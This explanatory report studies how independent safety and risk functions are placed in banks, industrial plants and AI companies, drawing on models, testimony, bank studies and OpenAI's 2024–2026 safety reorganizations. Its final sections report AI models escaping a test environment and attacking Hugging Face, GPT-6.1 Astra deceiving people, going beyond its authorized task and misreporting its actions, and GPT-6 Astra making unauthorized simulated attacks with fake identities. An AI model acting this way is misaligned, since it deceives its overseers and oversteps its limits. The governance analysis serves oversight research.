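In the last three rows, the trader always proposes the riskier investment. The risk manager still rejects many of these proposals but approves some bad ones, and the bank never receives the good proposals it should have. Landier and colleagues also find that independence works less well when the risky investment becomes riskier, because the trader gains from the larger profits and does not pay for the larger losses.

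They suggest charging more for capital when the signal is against an investment. In the example, an extra charge of $10,000 would lower the approval rate for the riskier investment from 30% to 20%, and the bonus for a risky success would have to exceed about $817,000 to tempt the trader. A large enough charge always works in the model, but the approach depends on good information. Before the 2008 crisis, the Swiss bank UBS passed its cheap funding on to its businesses without adjusting the charge for how they used the money.

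The trader may also be able to buy approval, for example by offering the risk manager a better-paid job on the trading desk. If the trader gives up $45,000 to give the risk manager a benefit of equal value, the chance of approval for the riskier investment rises from 30% to 75%. The trader can then expect about $56,000 from it, more than the $49,000 from the safer one. A risk manager who hopes to become a trader is therefore less independent than he or she appears on the organization chart.

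Landier and colleagues did not test their theoretical model on data from banks. The model also leaves out the objection about lost information, because it assumes that the trader and the risk manager see the same signal. For a chemical plant, it implies that making inspectors independent may achieve little while the plant manager has a very large production bonus. Competition can add to the problem. Bouvard and Lee (2016) show in a later model, in *Risk Management Failures*, that firms racing for the same trades can each find it rational to abandon risk management, although they would all be better off if they all kept it.

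### What Congress heard

The House Science Committee (2003) held a hearing on how to reorganize NASA. It asked witnesses from the Navy, the Aerospace Corporation and DuPont what independence meant in practice and how their organizations kept safety programs from blocking work, relieving everyone else of responsibility, or allowing endless arguments.

The chemical company DuPont made line managers responsible for safety. Grubbe (2003) testified in *Statement of Deborah L. Grubbe, P.E., DuPont before the House Science Committee* that each manager was the chief safety officer of their own part of the company, and that anyone could stop a job that seemed dangerous. The chief executive expected to hear of every death or lost-time injury within 24 hours. DuPont also had a corporate safety organization that acted as a watchdog, whose leader had no business or manufacturing role. It had about 750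 environmental, health and safety professionals, according to EHS Today's *DuPont's CEO Takes the Leadership Role in Safety*. As evidence of success, Grubbe said that over 80% of DuPont's 367 sites had no lost-time injuries in 2002. That figure mostly reflects everyday injuries and is a poor guide to the risk of explosions, as BP's record at Texas City showed.

The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that checks rockets for the US Air Force, was much more separate. It had its own management and about 2,400 scientists and engineers, made no products and did not compete for contracts. But its staff worked in the same place as the Air Force program teams and talked to them daily. *Statement of Mr. Ray F. Johnson* (Johnson, 2003) describes how the staff ran their own computer models, collected their own flight data and followed each rocket from manufacture to launch. About 1,000 specialists moved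 between programs as needed. Before a launch, the corporation sent the Air Force a letter on whether the rocket was ready, but an Air Force commander made the final decision.

This arrangement addresses several of the objections. The reviewers had detailed information, and the commander could not blame them for the decision to launch. But it is expensive, because the reviewers need at least as much technical experience as the contractors they check, and it did not prevent a series of launch failures in 1998 and 1999. Johnson attributed the failures partly to poor teamwork, and an outside review attributed them partly to the government dismantling its oversight too early.

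Bowman's program had the strongest safety record. Ships with the Navy's reactors had traveled more than 128 million miles without a reactor accident. But the program is weaker evidence against independence than Bowman's criticism of separate departments suggests, because it was itself independent of the fleet that operated the ships, and its director served an eight-year term set by law. Within the program, a small section of full-time safety experts checked that other staff were not starting to accept threats to safety as normal. Bowman's engineers decided which solutions were technically acceptable before they considered cost and schedule. If they disagreed, they presented both sides to Bowman in person.

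That arrangement depends heavily on the person in charge, and Gehman was wary of this at NASA. Two doctors there had recently questioned whether it was safe to send a new crew to the space station. NASA's leaders had intervened, but SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization* quotes Gehman as saying that "the system did not take care of this problem itself." He wanted a permanent process for such disputes because managers might be less helpful in a year or so, when cost and schedule pressure had returned.

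### Working compromises

Organizations can keep safety staff close to the work without giving line managers control over them. Three common arrangements answer different objections:

| Arrangement | Lost information | Less responsible managers | Too much caution | Safety for show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A central function pays specialists who work in operating teams | Largely solves it | Helps if managers still make the decisions | Helps, because specialists see what delays cost | Helps if specialists can refuse something |
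| Staff rotate between safety and operations | Largely solves it | Helps, because some managers have done safety work | Helps most | Does little |
| Separate bodies give advice and approval | Helps, because advisers stay close to the work | Helps if approvers can refuse a plan but not direct the work | Does little without deadlines | Helps if approval is compulsory |

BP adopted the first arrangement after Deepwater Horizon, and the Aerospace Corporation uses a similar one. The main weakness of this arrangement is that specialists may come to share the outlook of the people they work with every day, even if someone else pays them. The central function can counter this by moving them between sites every few years and by having a colleague from another site review some of their decisions.

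Rotation gives safety staff recent experience of operations, but it can also lead to the job offers that worried Landier and colleagues. At Credit Suisse, a former salesperson had to demand more margin from an old client. A company can reduce this risk by barring people from reviewing a unit they have just left, or from joining a unit they have reviewed within the last two years. It can also give staff operating experience without moving them to a new job. New engineers at the Navy's reactor program spent two weeks at a training reactor, six months at a laboratory and three weeks at a shipyard, then returned to headquarters.

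Separating advice from approval keeps people from judging plans they helped to write. Banks have often mixed the two. *Risk Management at Crunch Time* found that some risk departments wanted to be influential advisers, while others wanted formal control over how the bank measured performance. The approving body's power should be narrow. At an October 2003 meeting of a US nuclear safety board, summarized by the Department of Energy, one speaker said an independent technical organization would have "veto power, not directive power." An engineer with a veto can reject a repair, but the plant manager still has to find a better one and remains responsible for it.

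A similar argument supports separating the estimate of a risk from the decision to accept it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for organizing a single large AI project, cites a 1983 National Research Council report on this point. Estimating a risk means describing it as accurately as possible, but accepting it requires a value judgment, and people who do both may let that judgment influence their estimate. The proposal suggests weekly meetings between the teams so that they still share information.

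None of these arrangements fully solves the problem that reviewers lose nothing by delaying a plan. A deadline helps, but if the plan goes ahead automatically when the deadline passes, its manager gains by supplying data slowly, and if it is rejected automatically, the reviewer can block it by doing nothing. A better rule is to send the dispute to the chief executive at the deadline, with each side's written estimate of what the delay and an accident would cost. Work would stay on hold in the meantime, and both sides would have to explain to the chief executive why they had not settled the dispute.

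## Do better-placed risk functions reduce harm?

The arguments for well-placed safety staff rest mostly on accident investigations, theoretical models and case studies such as Hopkins's. These cannot show whether organizations with such staff suffer less harm than others. The best measurements come from banks, because listed US banks publish a lot about their senior executives and board committees, and their mistakes show up in loan records and share prices within a few years.

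### An index of risk management

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed US bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. They went through the companies' filings for 1994 to 2009 and recorded six things for each year:

- whether the company had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
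- whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives
- how the risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board committee that oversaw risk had worked in banking or finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average for that year

The researchers combined the six items into an index using principal component analysis, a statistical method that gives the most weight to items that tend to rise and fall together. This meant they didn't have to decide which items matter most. But an item can rise and fall with the others without doing much to reduce risk.

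The index does not include reporting lines or budgets. It uses pay as a sign of influence. Ellul and Yerramilli had to estimate the pay of any risk officer who was not among a company's five highest-paid executives, because companies do not have to disclose it.

Their main outcome was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, which averaged 4.7% across the sample. When they compared different banks, an index score one standard deviation higher was associated with 5.4% lower tail risk the next year. Tail risk was 13.2% lower when they compared each bank only with itself over time. The average fall on those days would shrink from 4.7% to between 4.1% and 4.4%, a modest improvement.

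Banks that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 also did better in the 2007–2008 crisis. They had fewer bad loans and higher profits, and their tail risk was 10.6% lower for each standard deviation increase in the index. The reason is less clear. Once the researchers accounted for the very large holdings of the biggest banks, higher scores were no longer linked to holding fewer of the risky mortgage securities that set off the crisis.

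Different parts of the index explained different results. Higher profits in the crisis were associated mainly with a well-paid risk officer, while fewer bad loans and lower tail risk were associated mainly with an experienced and active board committee.

### Careful banks choose strong risk officers

A bank run by cautious people may avoid bad loans and also appoint a powerful risk officer. Suppose half of all banks are cautious and half are reckless, and that 80% of the cautious banks have a strong risk officer, compared with 20% of the reckless ones. A crisis bankrupts 2% of the cautious banks and 10% of the reckless ones, and the risk officers make no difference. Then 3.6% of the banks with a strong risk officer fail, compared with 8.4% of the others. A researcher who could not observe caution would conclude that strong risk officers cut failures by more than half.

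The bias can also go the other way. A bank that plans to take large risks may hire a strong risk officer to control them, which would hide a real benefit. Ellul and Yerramilli found signs of this, since banks with less capital and more derivatives trading had higher scores.

They used the Russian financial crisis of 1998 to see which tendency was stronger. If banks fit their risk management to the risks they take, the banks that did worst in 1998 should have strengthened it most afterward. Those banks did not, and their risk management scores stayed below those of other banks in the following decade. This suggests lasting differences in attitude, like those between the cautious and reckless banks in the example.

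Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of attitudes that never change, but not of those that do, as when a new chief executive cuts risky trading and promotes the risk officer in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore predicted each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000, which a change of attitude at one bank could hardly affect. Higher predicted scores still went with lower risk. This evidence helps but isn't conclusive, because banks of similar size may also have similar businesses and face similar supervision. Ellul and Yerramilli believe that strong risk management restrains risk-taking and that changing attitudes affect both risk management and risk-taking, and they say the two effects are very hard to separate.

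### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) studied the reporting line itself in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*. For 85 fairly large US banks, they recorded whom the chief risk officer reported to in 2006, then measured shareholder returns from July 2007 to December 2008. The banks' shares lost 26% on average over that period.

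After adjustment for size, capital and other differences, banks whose risk officer reported to the board had stock returns an estimated 24 percentage points higher than other banks. Where the risk officer reported to the chief executive, returns were an estimated 28 points lower. If a typical bank's share fell from $100 to $74, a share in a bank whose risk officer reported to the board would have fallen to about $98, and a share in one whose risk officer reported to the chief executive to about $46. Return on equity showed the same pattern.

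These effects are very large, but only seven of the 85 banks had a risk officer who reported to the board, and only six had one who reported to the chief executive. The estimates are therefore imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of about 7 to 41 points for the benefit of reporting to the board and almost zero to 55 points for the harm from reporting to the chief executive. In a group of seven, one bank that did 70 points better than expected for some unrelated reason would raise the group's average by 10 points.

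The result for reporting to the chief executive is also strange. Most of the other banks had no chief risk officer, or had a head of risk who usually reported to the chief financial officer. Taken literally, the estimates mean that a bank was better off with a less senior head of risk than with one who reported to the chief executive. Aebi and colleagues suggest that a chief executive who wants growth will neglect the risk officer's concerns. That could explain why reporting to the chief executive didn't help, but not why it would do harm. The six banks may have had riskier businesses in ways the adjustments missed, and Aebi and colleagues could not rule this out.

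They also found that banks with a larger share of independent directors did no better in the crisis, and in some comparisons did worse, possibly because these boards had pushed for the risks that shareholders wanted before 2007. If so, a risk officer with direct access to the board would still need directors who were willing to accept lower profits in good years.

Having a separate risk committee did not help by itself either. In the main estimate, having one was associated with returns 31 points lower, but each meeting that year was associated with returns almost 5 points higher. A committee would have had to meet seven times a year for returns to be higher than with no committee, and the average was about four.

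### When the law requires a risk officer

A change in the law can separate the effect of having a risk officer from the effect of the bank's own attitudes. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed US banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. Banks that already had both did not have to change, but others had to create them whether they wanted to or not.

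*Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, by Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, uses this difference to make two comparisons with data from 2005 to 2018. The first compares changes in risk at banks that had to adopt a committee or risk officer with those at banks that already had one. The second compares banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it. The paper measures risk mainly by how much a bank's share price moved from day to day. Other measures include bad loans, derivatives and the estimated chance of default.

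*What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) reports no evidence that either of Dodd-Frank's risk oversight requirements reduced risk. Across 120 versions of the analysis, risk was significantly lower in 3%, about what chance would produce, and significantly higher in 14%. The remaining 83% showed no significant difference. One possible reason for the increases is that bankers trusted the new oversight and so took more risk. That would fit the finding by Pernell, Jung and Dobbin that derivatives holdings rose after banks appointed chief risk officers.

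This is better evidence about cause than the earlier studies provide, but it covers only whether a bank had a committee or a risk officer, not how much power they had. A bank that did not want a risk officer could appoint a weak one. The test at the threshold included only banks with between $3 billion and $17 billion in assets. Too few banks were near $50 billion for a similar test of chief risk officers, so the result for them relies on the other comparison alone.

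*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, also reported strong evidence that risk fell after the law passed. The end of the financial crisis and the other parts of the law are at least as likely as the new risk committees to have caused the fall, but anyone who compared only banks with new committees before and after the law would probably have credited the committees.

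Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, also found that risk did not fall at banks forced by law to adopt a risk committee. Banks that had already set one up voluntarily had lower risk, especially if the committee's members had more expertise in risk. Stulz and colleagues argue that not every bank benefits from a committee, because a bank that mostly makes simple loans can monitor them through its audit committee, while a large derivatives trader needs specialists.

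It is plausible that committees make complex banks safer, but also that cautious banks choose committees and would have been safer anyway. Regulators should require committees at complex banks if they help there, but requiring them anywhere will achieve little if they are only a sign of caution. The law's effects can't show which explanation is right, because the most complex banks mostly had committees already.

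Stulz and colleagues also interviewed committee chairs and concluded that the committees actively monitored managers rather than just approving their proposals. But tasks required by regulators took up about half of the committees' meeting time. A legal requirement can therefore create a committee but leave it less time to look for risks regulators haven't listed.

### A second signature on a loan

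A much larger effect appears when risk managers have power over individual decisions. In *Playing the Devil's Advocate*, Berg (2015) analyzed 75,000 mortgage applications at a large European bank. The bank scored each application on facts such as income, and those on the risky side of a cutoff also needed approval from risk management. The bank moved the cutoff during the period, and Berg compared applications just on either side of it to separate the effect of the approval from the quality of the borrower. Requiring approval reduced default rates by more than half.

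According to Berg's 2014 working paper, the bank had given loan officers and risk managers opposing incentives, with loan officers working for volume and risk managers responsible for risk. In slides from the same year, Berg compared the risk manager to the devil's advocate, the church official who argued against making someone a saint. The official knew no more than the candidate's supporters but had different incentives. He rarely had to block anyone, because the supporters put forward better candidates when they expected opposition. In Landier and colleagues' model, the risk manager changes the trader's behavior in the same way.

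This is the strongest evidence that an independent check can reduce losses. It comes from one bank, where the check was compulsory, it applied to a clearly defined decision, and the reviewer could refuse approval. Many safety functions lack these features. Mortgages are also small, familiar risks. A bank learns within a few years which loans went bad, and a risk manager who has seen thousands of applications can learn from them, whereas someone who reviews chemical plant restarts may never see one end in an explosion.

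### Decentralized safety and fewer injuries

One study outside banking seems to point the other way. In *Safety and Organizational Design Factors*, Lauver and Trank (2012) surveyed managers at 54 US organizations, mostly manufacturers, and found fewer injuries where responsibility for safety was more decentralized.

The researchers recruited organizations through advertisements at business associations and safety councils in one Midwestern state. Of the 112 that replied, 54 completed the survey and 48 supplied usable injury records. The researchers averaged injuries over five years and gave more weight to serious ones. The correlation between decentralization and injuries was −0.37, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.60 to −0.15, and the link was the same size after they adjusted for industry and number of employees. Squaring the correlation suggests that decentralization accounts for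 about 14% of the variation in injuries.

The sample was small and self-selected, and senior managers provided all the ratings. A manager whose plant has few injuries may well say that everyone there takes part in safety. Lauver and Trank also corrected their figures for measurement error, which makes correlations larger.

More importantly, the study measured decentralization by asking managers to rate five statements, including whether safety was everyone's concern, whether all departments had a say in safety policies, and whether various departments helped to enforce them. None of these concerns who appoints the head of safety or sets an inspector's pay. BP after 2010 could have scored high on most of the statements while its specialists answered to a central division. DuPont, which had a corporate safety watchdog and let anyone stop a dangerous job, probably would have too. The study supports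 involving workers in safety, but it is weak evidence against a separate reporting line for specialists.

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the Deepwater Horizon blowout. Hopkins blamed a structure that left engineers under local managers. Lauver and Trank disagree, citing a national commission's finding that BP's reorganization before the blowout, which replaced local responsibility for each well with management by function, caused confusion and slow decisions. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a company can blur responsibility for a well without giving its engineers any more independence.

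### Do disasters need a different structure?

Defenders of central safety functions can reply that Lauver and Trank measured the wrong harm. A worker who sees a slippery floor can often deal with it the same day, so local control suits such hazards. A thinning pipe may need an ultrasonic survey, an engineer's calculation and a costly shutdown, so it makes sense to involve specialists whose careers do not depend on the plant's output.

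This reply is a convincing reason not to apply the injury result to explosions, but a much less convincing argument that centralization prevents explosions, because no comparable survey has measured that. A handful of accident investigations is also weak evidence, though in a different way from the injury data.

The two kinds of harm also partly overlap. Warnings of a disaster often begin with something an operator sees, like the liquid levels that nobody reported at Texas City. Widespread participation could therefore help with major hazards too, if a specialist hears what the operators know and can act on it.

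### How many plant-years?

Comparing the number of major accidents at plants with and without an independent safety function would be unlikely to show whether independence reduces harm, because such accidents are rare. Suppose a plant without an independent function has a 1 in 200 chance of a major accident each year, and independence halves this to 1 in 400. Over 1,000 plant-years in each group (100 plants for ten years, for example), researchers would expect 5 accidents without independence and 2.5 with it. Chance could easily produce a difference that small or reverse it.

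For an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, the number of plant-years needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × (r₁ + r₂) / (r₁ − r₂)²

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two yearly accident rates, and 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and the 80% chance of detecting the difference. With rates of 0.005 and 0.0025, n is about 9,400, so researchers would need that many plant-years with independence and the same number without it. They would expect about 24 accidents with independence and 47 without. With 100 plants in each group, the study would take 94 years.

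A clean record at the reformed plants is a limited test of whether the reform worked. If their accident rate were still one per 200 plant-years, they would have about a 5% chance of going 600 plant-years without an accident, so a clean record over that period would be good evidence of improvement. But even if the reform had halved the rate, the chance would be only 22%, so the plants would usually have at least one accident despite the improvement.

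More frequent events are far easier to study. The rates below are only illustrations:

| Event | Yearly rate without independence | Plant-years needed in each group to detect a halving | Time with 100 plants in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major explosion | 1 in 200 | 9,400 | 94 years |
| Serious fire | 1 in 20 | 940 | 9 years |
| Large leak of flammable material | 1 a year | 47 | 6 months |

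Banks partly share this problem. Their share prices provide daily data, but a crisis hits all of them at once. A study of 85 banks in 2007–2008 therefore covers only one crisis, and different mistakes may cause losses in the next.

### Reforms after disasters, and misleading charts

A reform that follows an accident can also look effective by chance. A plant with a constant 1 in 200 chance of a major accident each year has about a 90% chance of going the next 20 years without one, even if it changes nothing. If it has an accident, reorganizes and then runs safely for two decades, its managers will naturally credit the reorganization.

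Organization charts introduce a different error because they do not show informal influence. A risk officer may report to the board on paper but owe the job to the chief executive, while another with no formal line to the board may talk to its chair every week. Suppose 20% of the safety functions that look independent are not, and 20% of those that look dependent have real influence. If real independence halves the accident rate from 0.50% to 0.25%, plants whose safety functions look independent will have a rate of 0.30%, and the others 0.45%. The reduction will appear to be a third instead of a half, and researchers will need about 26,000 plant-years in each group to detect it. A study that finds no effect may therefore have measured independence badly.

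A large company could produce better evidence than any of these studies. If it had 40 similar plants, it could give safety specialists their own reporting line at 20 chosen at random and extend the change to the others later. If plants averaged one large leak a year, less than two and a half years of data would be enough to detect a halving of that rate. The company would have to count only leaks too big to hide, because independent specialists would probably report small ones that plant managers used to leave out, making the reformed plants look more dangerous.

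## Where do safety teams sit in AI companies?

No AI company has run such an experiment. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has tried several arrangements, but one after another and while much else was changing. At the start of 2026 its safety teams answered to the chief executive, Sam Altman. By August they answered to a vice president responsible for both research and safety. A committee of the board oversees them by a separate route. Some of the changes are better documented than others:

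| Date | Change | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI moves its Superalignment team into the research division | OpenAI confirmed it |
| September 2024 | The board's safety committee becomes independent | OpenAI announced it |
| February 2026 | OpenAI disbands the Mission Alignment team | Press reports |
| March 2026 | Altman gives up direct oversight of safety and security | Press report of what Altman told staff |
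| July 2026 | Safety teams move under a vice president of research and safety, and the head of safety systems leaves | Press reports of internal memos, plus a statement from the chief research officer |
| End of July 2026 | OpenAI disbands the Preparedness team | Reported by the *Financial Times*, denied by OpenAI |
| September 2026 | OpenAI shelves a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI confirmed it |

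### OpenAI's earlier safety teams

OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in 2023 to study how to control AI systems more capable than people, and promised it a share of the company's computing power. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products," according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. A second team, AGI Readiness, ended that October when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. The Mission Alignment team lasted 16 months, and its leader, Joshua Achiam, then became the company's "chief futurist."

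A team's work may continue after the team closes, and the first two teams closed after their leaders had left. But researchers who move to another division get a new boss, who decides what they work on next.

### From the chief executive to the research division

The Information reported that Altman told staff in March 2026 that he was giving up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to focus on raising capital, supply chains and "building datacenters at unprecedented scale." Mark Chen, the chief research officer, took over safety, and Greg Brockman, the president, took over security, according to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, which relays the same report.

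The change ended the safety teams' reporting line to the chief executive, Sam Altman, and separated them from the security staff, who protect the company's computers and models. Both groups have to respond when a model breaks out of a test environment, but after March they had no common boss below Altman.

In July, Chen told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety systems since 2024, left, and Saachi Jain replaced him, initially as interim head. If Glaese reports to Chen, there are now two managers between Jain and Altman. If each passed on 70% of valid warnings, as in the earlier example, about half of Jain's would reach Altman through them. Jain can also call Altman directly, but would have to consider how Glaese and Chen might react.

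The *Financial Times* then reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's own models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that its leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain.

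The two accounts agree on who does the work but disagree on whether those people still form a team. This matters most for risks that cross subjects. A model that can both find software flaws and improve itself might look tolerable to the cybersecurity leader and to the self-improvement leader, yet be dangerous overall. Constantin writes that no single team now sees the overall risk. According to OpenAI, Jain does, and he is also responsible for the rest of safety systems. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* reports that OpenAI had hired a separate head of Preparedness earlier in the year, who was still there when Heidecke's departure became public. The company's reply in August did not mention that post.

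Other senior staff with safety roles left that summer, including Achiam, ethics head Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Their exits were part of a wider turnover before an expected stock market listing, in which the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer also left. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* cites a source who described the departures as an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. This makes it harder to read them as a judgment on safety, but Jain's teams still lost several experienced people within weeks.

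### Integration and independence

Chen justified the July change by saying that safety staff should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. This argument is probably stronger for AI than for a refinery, because many of a model's faults come from its training. If a model learns to hide its mistakes, a test before launch may reveal the problem, but fixing it can mean repeating part of the training. A safety researcher who helps plan the training might prevent the problem.

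In 2024, several AI safety experts outside OpenAI similarly told The Information that keeping the company's Superalignment team apart from other researchers might have been a problem from the start, partly because it can create an "us-versus-them dynamic."

Critics reply that a safety team inside the research division has less independence and less power to delay or block a product. Research chiefs presumably want their models released, and at OpenAI they now have a say in the careers of the people who test those models.

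Chen's argument is about where safety researchers work and when they join a project, while the critics care about who the researchers report to. A company can decide these separately. After Deepwater Horizon, BP placed safety specialists in its operating units but had them report to a central division. OpenAI could likewise keep safety researchers in the teams that train models while Jain reported to Altman or to the board's committee. The researchers would then be involved in decisions and informed about the work, as Woods recommended, and would keep the independence he also wanted. Chen's stated reason supports the first half of the July change much better than the second.

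A better reporting line would not stop researchers from judging models they had helped to make safer. OpenAI could have different people make the models safer and judge them, even within one division.

Reporting to Altman was not obviously better. In 2024 The Information cited the concentration of power under Altman as a reason to doubt that OpenAI would put safety first. A chief executive who is raising money for data centers is under as much financial pressure as anyone, and may have little time for a long argument about test results. In Aebi and colleagues' small sample, banks whose risk officers reported to the chief executive did worse in the financial crisis. An attentive research chief could be more useful to Jain than a distracted chief executive, though Jain would then depend on the research chief's goodwill.

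### The route through the board

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, after the leaders of its Superalignment team resigned. The first members were Altman, the chief executive, and three other directors, who together made up half of the eight-person board. Altman was therefore helping to advise the board on the safety of his own company's decisions. That September, OpenAI made the committee independent and gave it authority to delay a model's release, according to Peters in *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*. Zico Kolter chaired it, and Altman was no longer a member.

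OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that controls the business, OpenAI Group PBC, and owns a large part of it. The committee oversees safety and security at both organizations. This gives it some protection from financial pressure, since the Foundation's purpose is charitable. But the Foundation's charitable work depends partly on the value of its stake in the business, and Bret Taylor chairs the boards of both organizations.

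The OpenAI Foundation has also appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano led research at OpenAI on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) from 2017 to 2021 and founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. Before Texas City, BP's board had nobody with a background in refinery operations or process safety, and this appointment fills the equivalent gap. Christiano can attend meetings of the business's board but cannot vote. Christiano also advises the US government's center for AI standards, but will take no part in the center's work on OpenAI or in any of the center's model evaluations.

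According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs before release. OpenAI's top executives approve or reject the recommendation, and they can also decide without the group. A committee oversees their decisions, and the board can reverse them.

At OpenAI, a release can therefore go ahead unless the committee intervenes, whereas under SUBSAFE a submarine stays on the surface until the safety authority is satisfied. The difference matters when directors are busy or the evidence is unclear, because the committee may then do nothing.

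The committee also relies on the company's leaders to brief it on safety tests. It can ask for more information, but only if it knows what to ask for. If an executive leaves out a worrying result, the warning may be lost both within management and at the committee. OpenAI could reduce this risk with little extra work by having the advisory group send every recommendation to the committee and the executives at the same time.

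### Which executive is responsible?

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets new laws in California and the European Union. Its section on responsibility makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the EU's code of practice. The Irish company's board oversees the most serious risks for EU purposes, and the section does not name an executive.

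A regulator can use OpenAI's framework to tell which company to fine, but the framework is less helpful to an employee who wants to know which executive has to answer a warning. US aviation rules, by contrast, require each airline to identify one person who controls the budget and is ultimately responsible for safety.

The heads of safety systems and Preparedness, the general counsel and several others may propose changes to the document, and OpenAI's lawyers run the process. OpenAI presents important changes to the board's committee "for oversight," which is weaker than requiring its consent, and publishes its reasons within 30 days. A reorganization like the one in July can change how the process works even if the text stays the same.

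### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Jain said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within its authorized task and the other whether it reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

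Jain explained the decision but did not necessarily make it. News reports attribute it to OpenAI as a whole. If the company followed its own framework, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and top executives accepted it. Alternatively, Altman could have decided alone, or the board's committee could have insisted on it.

A safety team with no reporting line to the chief executive produced findings that stopped a major product, regardless of who made the decision. The delay was expensive. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) notes that OpenAI announced the delay the day before its developer conference and that some users promised to switch to models from its competitor Anthropic. This is good evidence that a safety team can have influence without direct access to the chief executive.

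OpenAI's decision to delay its latest model is weaker evidence that the new structure works, because the company was under unusual pressure to be careful. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that in August the company had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources toward safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. Forty-two state attorneys general were also investigating the company. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) describes the delay as part of a wider industry push to slow down until safety measures catch up.

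Suppose an influential safety team at OpenAI would have had a 90% chance of getting this model stopped, and outside pressure would have had a 60% chance of stopping it if the team had little influence. Someone who thought both kinds of team equally likely should then raise their estimate that the team is influential from 50% to only 60% after learning that the model was stopped.

The case was also fairly easy to argue, because Jain could point to two tests on which the new model, GPT-6.1, did worse than the one already on sale. It would be harder to stop a model that did better than its predecessor but was still too dangerous. OpenAI's process had allowed the release of GPT-6.1's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. On the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models,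 for example by using fake identities to deceive developers.

Jackson thinks OpenAI probably made the right decision but argues that no private company should be making it, since a competitor can take advantage of the delay. A safety team can be fully independent of its company's managers and still have no effect on what competitors release, so better reporting lines cannot replace regulation. They would still matter under regulation because a government reviewer would depend heavily on what the company's own staff had found and felt free to report.

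### Scoring twelve companies' promises

Most of what outsiders know about the structure of other AI companies comes from their safety frameworks, which describe how the companies will manage the most serious risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, compares twelve of them.

The researchers scored each company from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A company got 0% if its framework did not mention the subject, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps and 100% for an exemplary one. Firm wording such as "we will" scored higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider." One researcher gave the first scores for governance, which covers who decides, who can object and who audits. Another scored the remaining criteria, and two more reviewed all the scores.

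The median overall score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. The median governance score was 20%, but a company that copied its peers' best practice on every point would have scored 75%, the largest such gap in the study. This suggests that companies could improve their governance without waiting for new research, by adopting what competitors have already put in writing.

Scores on independence were very uneven. For an executive risk officer, Anthropic got 75%, three companies got 25% and the other eight got 0%, so the median was 0%. One of the three was Cohere, whose chief executive delegates authority over risk to the chief scientist, much as Altman delegated safety to the chief research officer. For a board risk committee, OpenAI and Naver got 90%, Anthropic got 25% and the other nine companies got 10% or less. For internal audit, Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, and seven companies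 got 0%.

Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for having a procedure to decide whether to release a model, so most have written down how they make the decision. Far fewer have said who may challenge it. Amazon, for example, sends a report to senior leaders if a model turns out to have a dangerous capability, and the first recipient it lists is the senior vice president in charge of the team that built the model.

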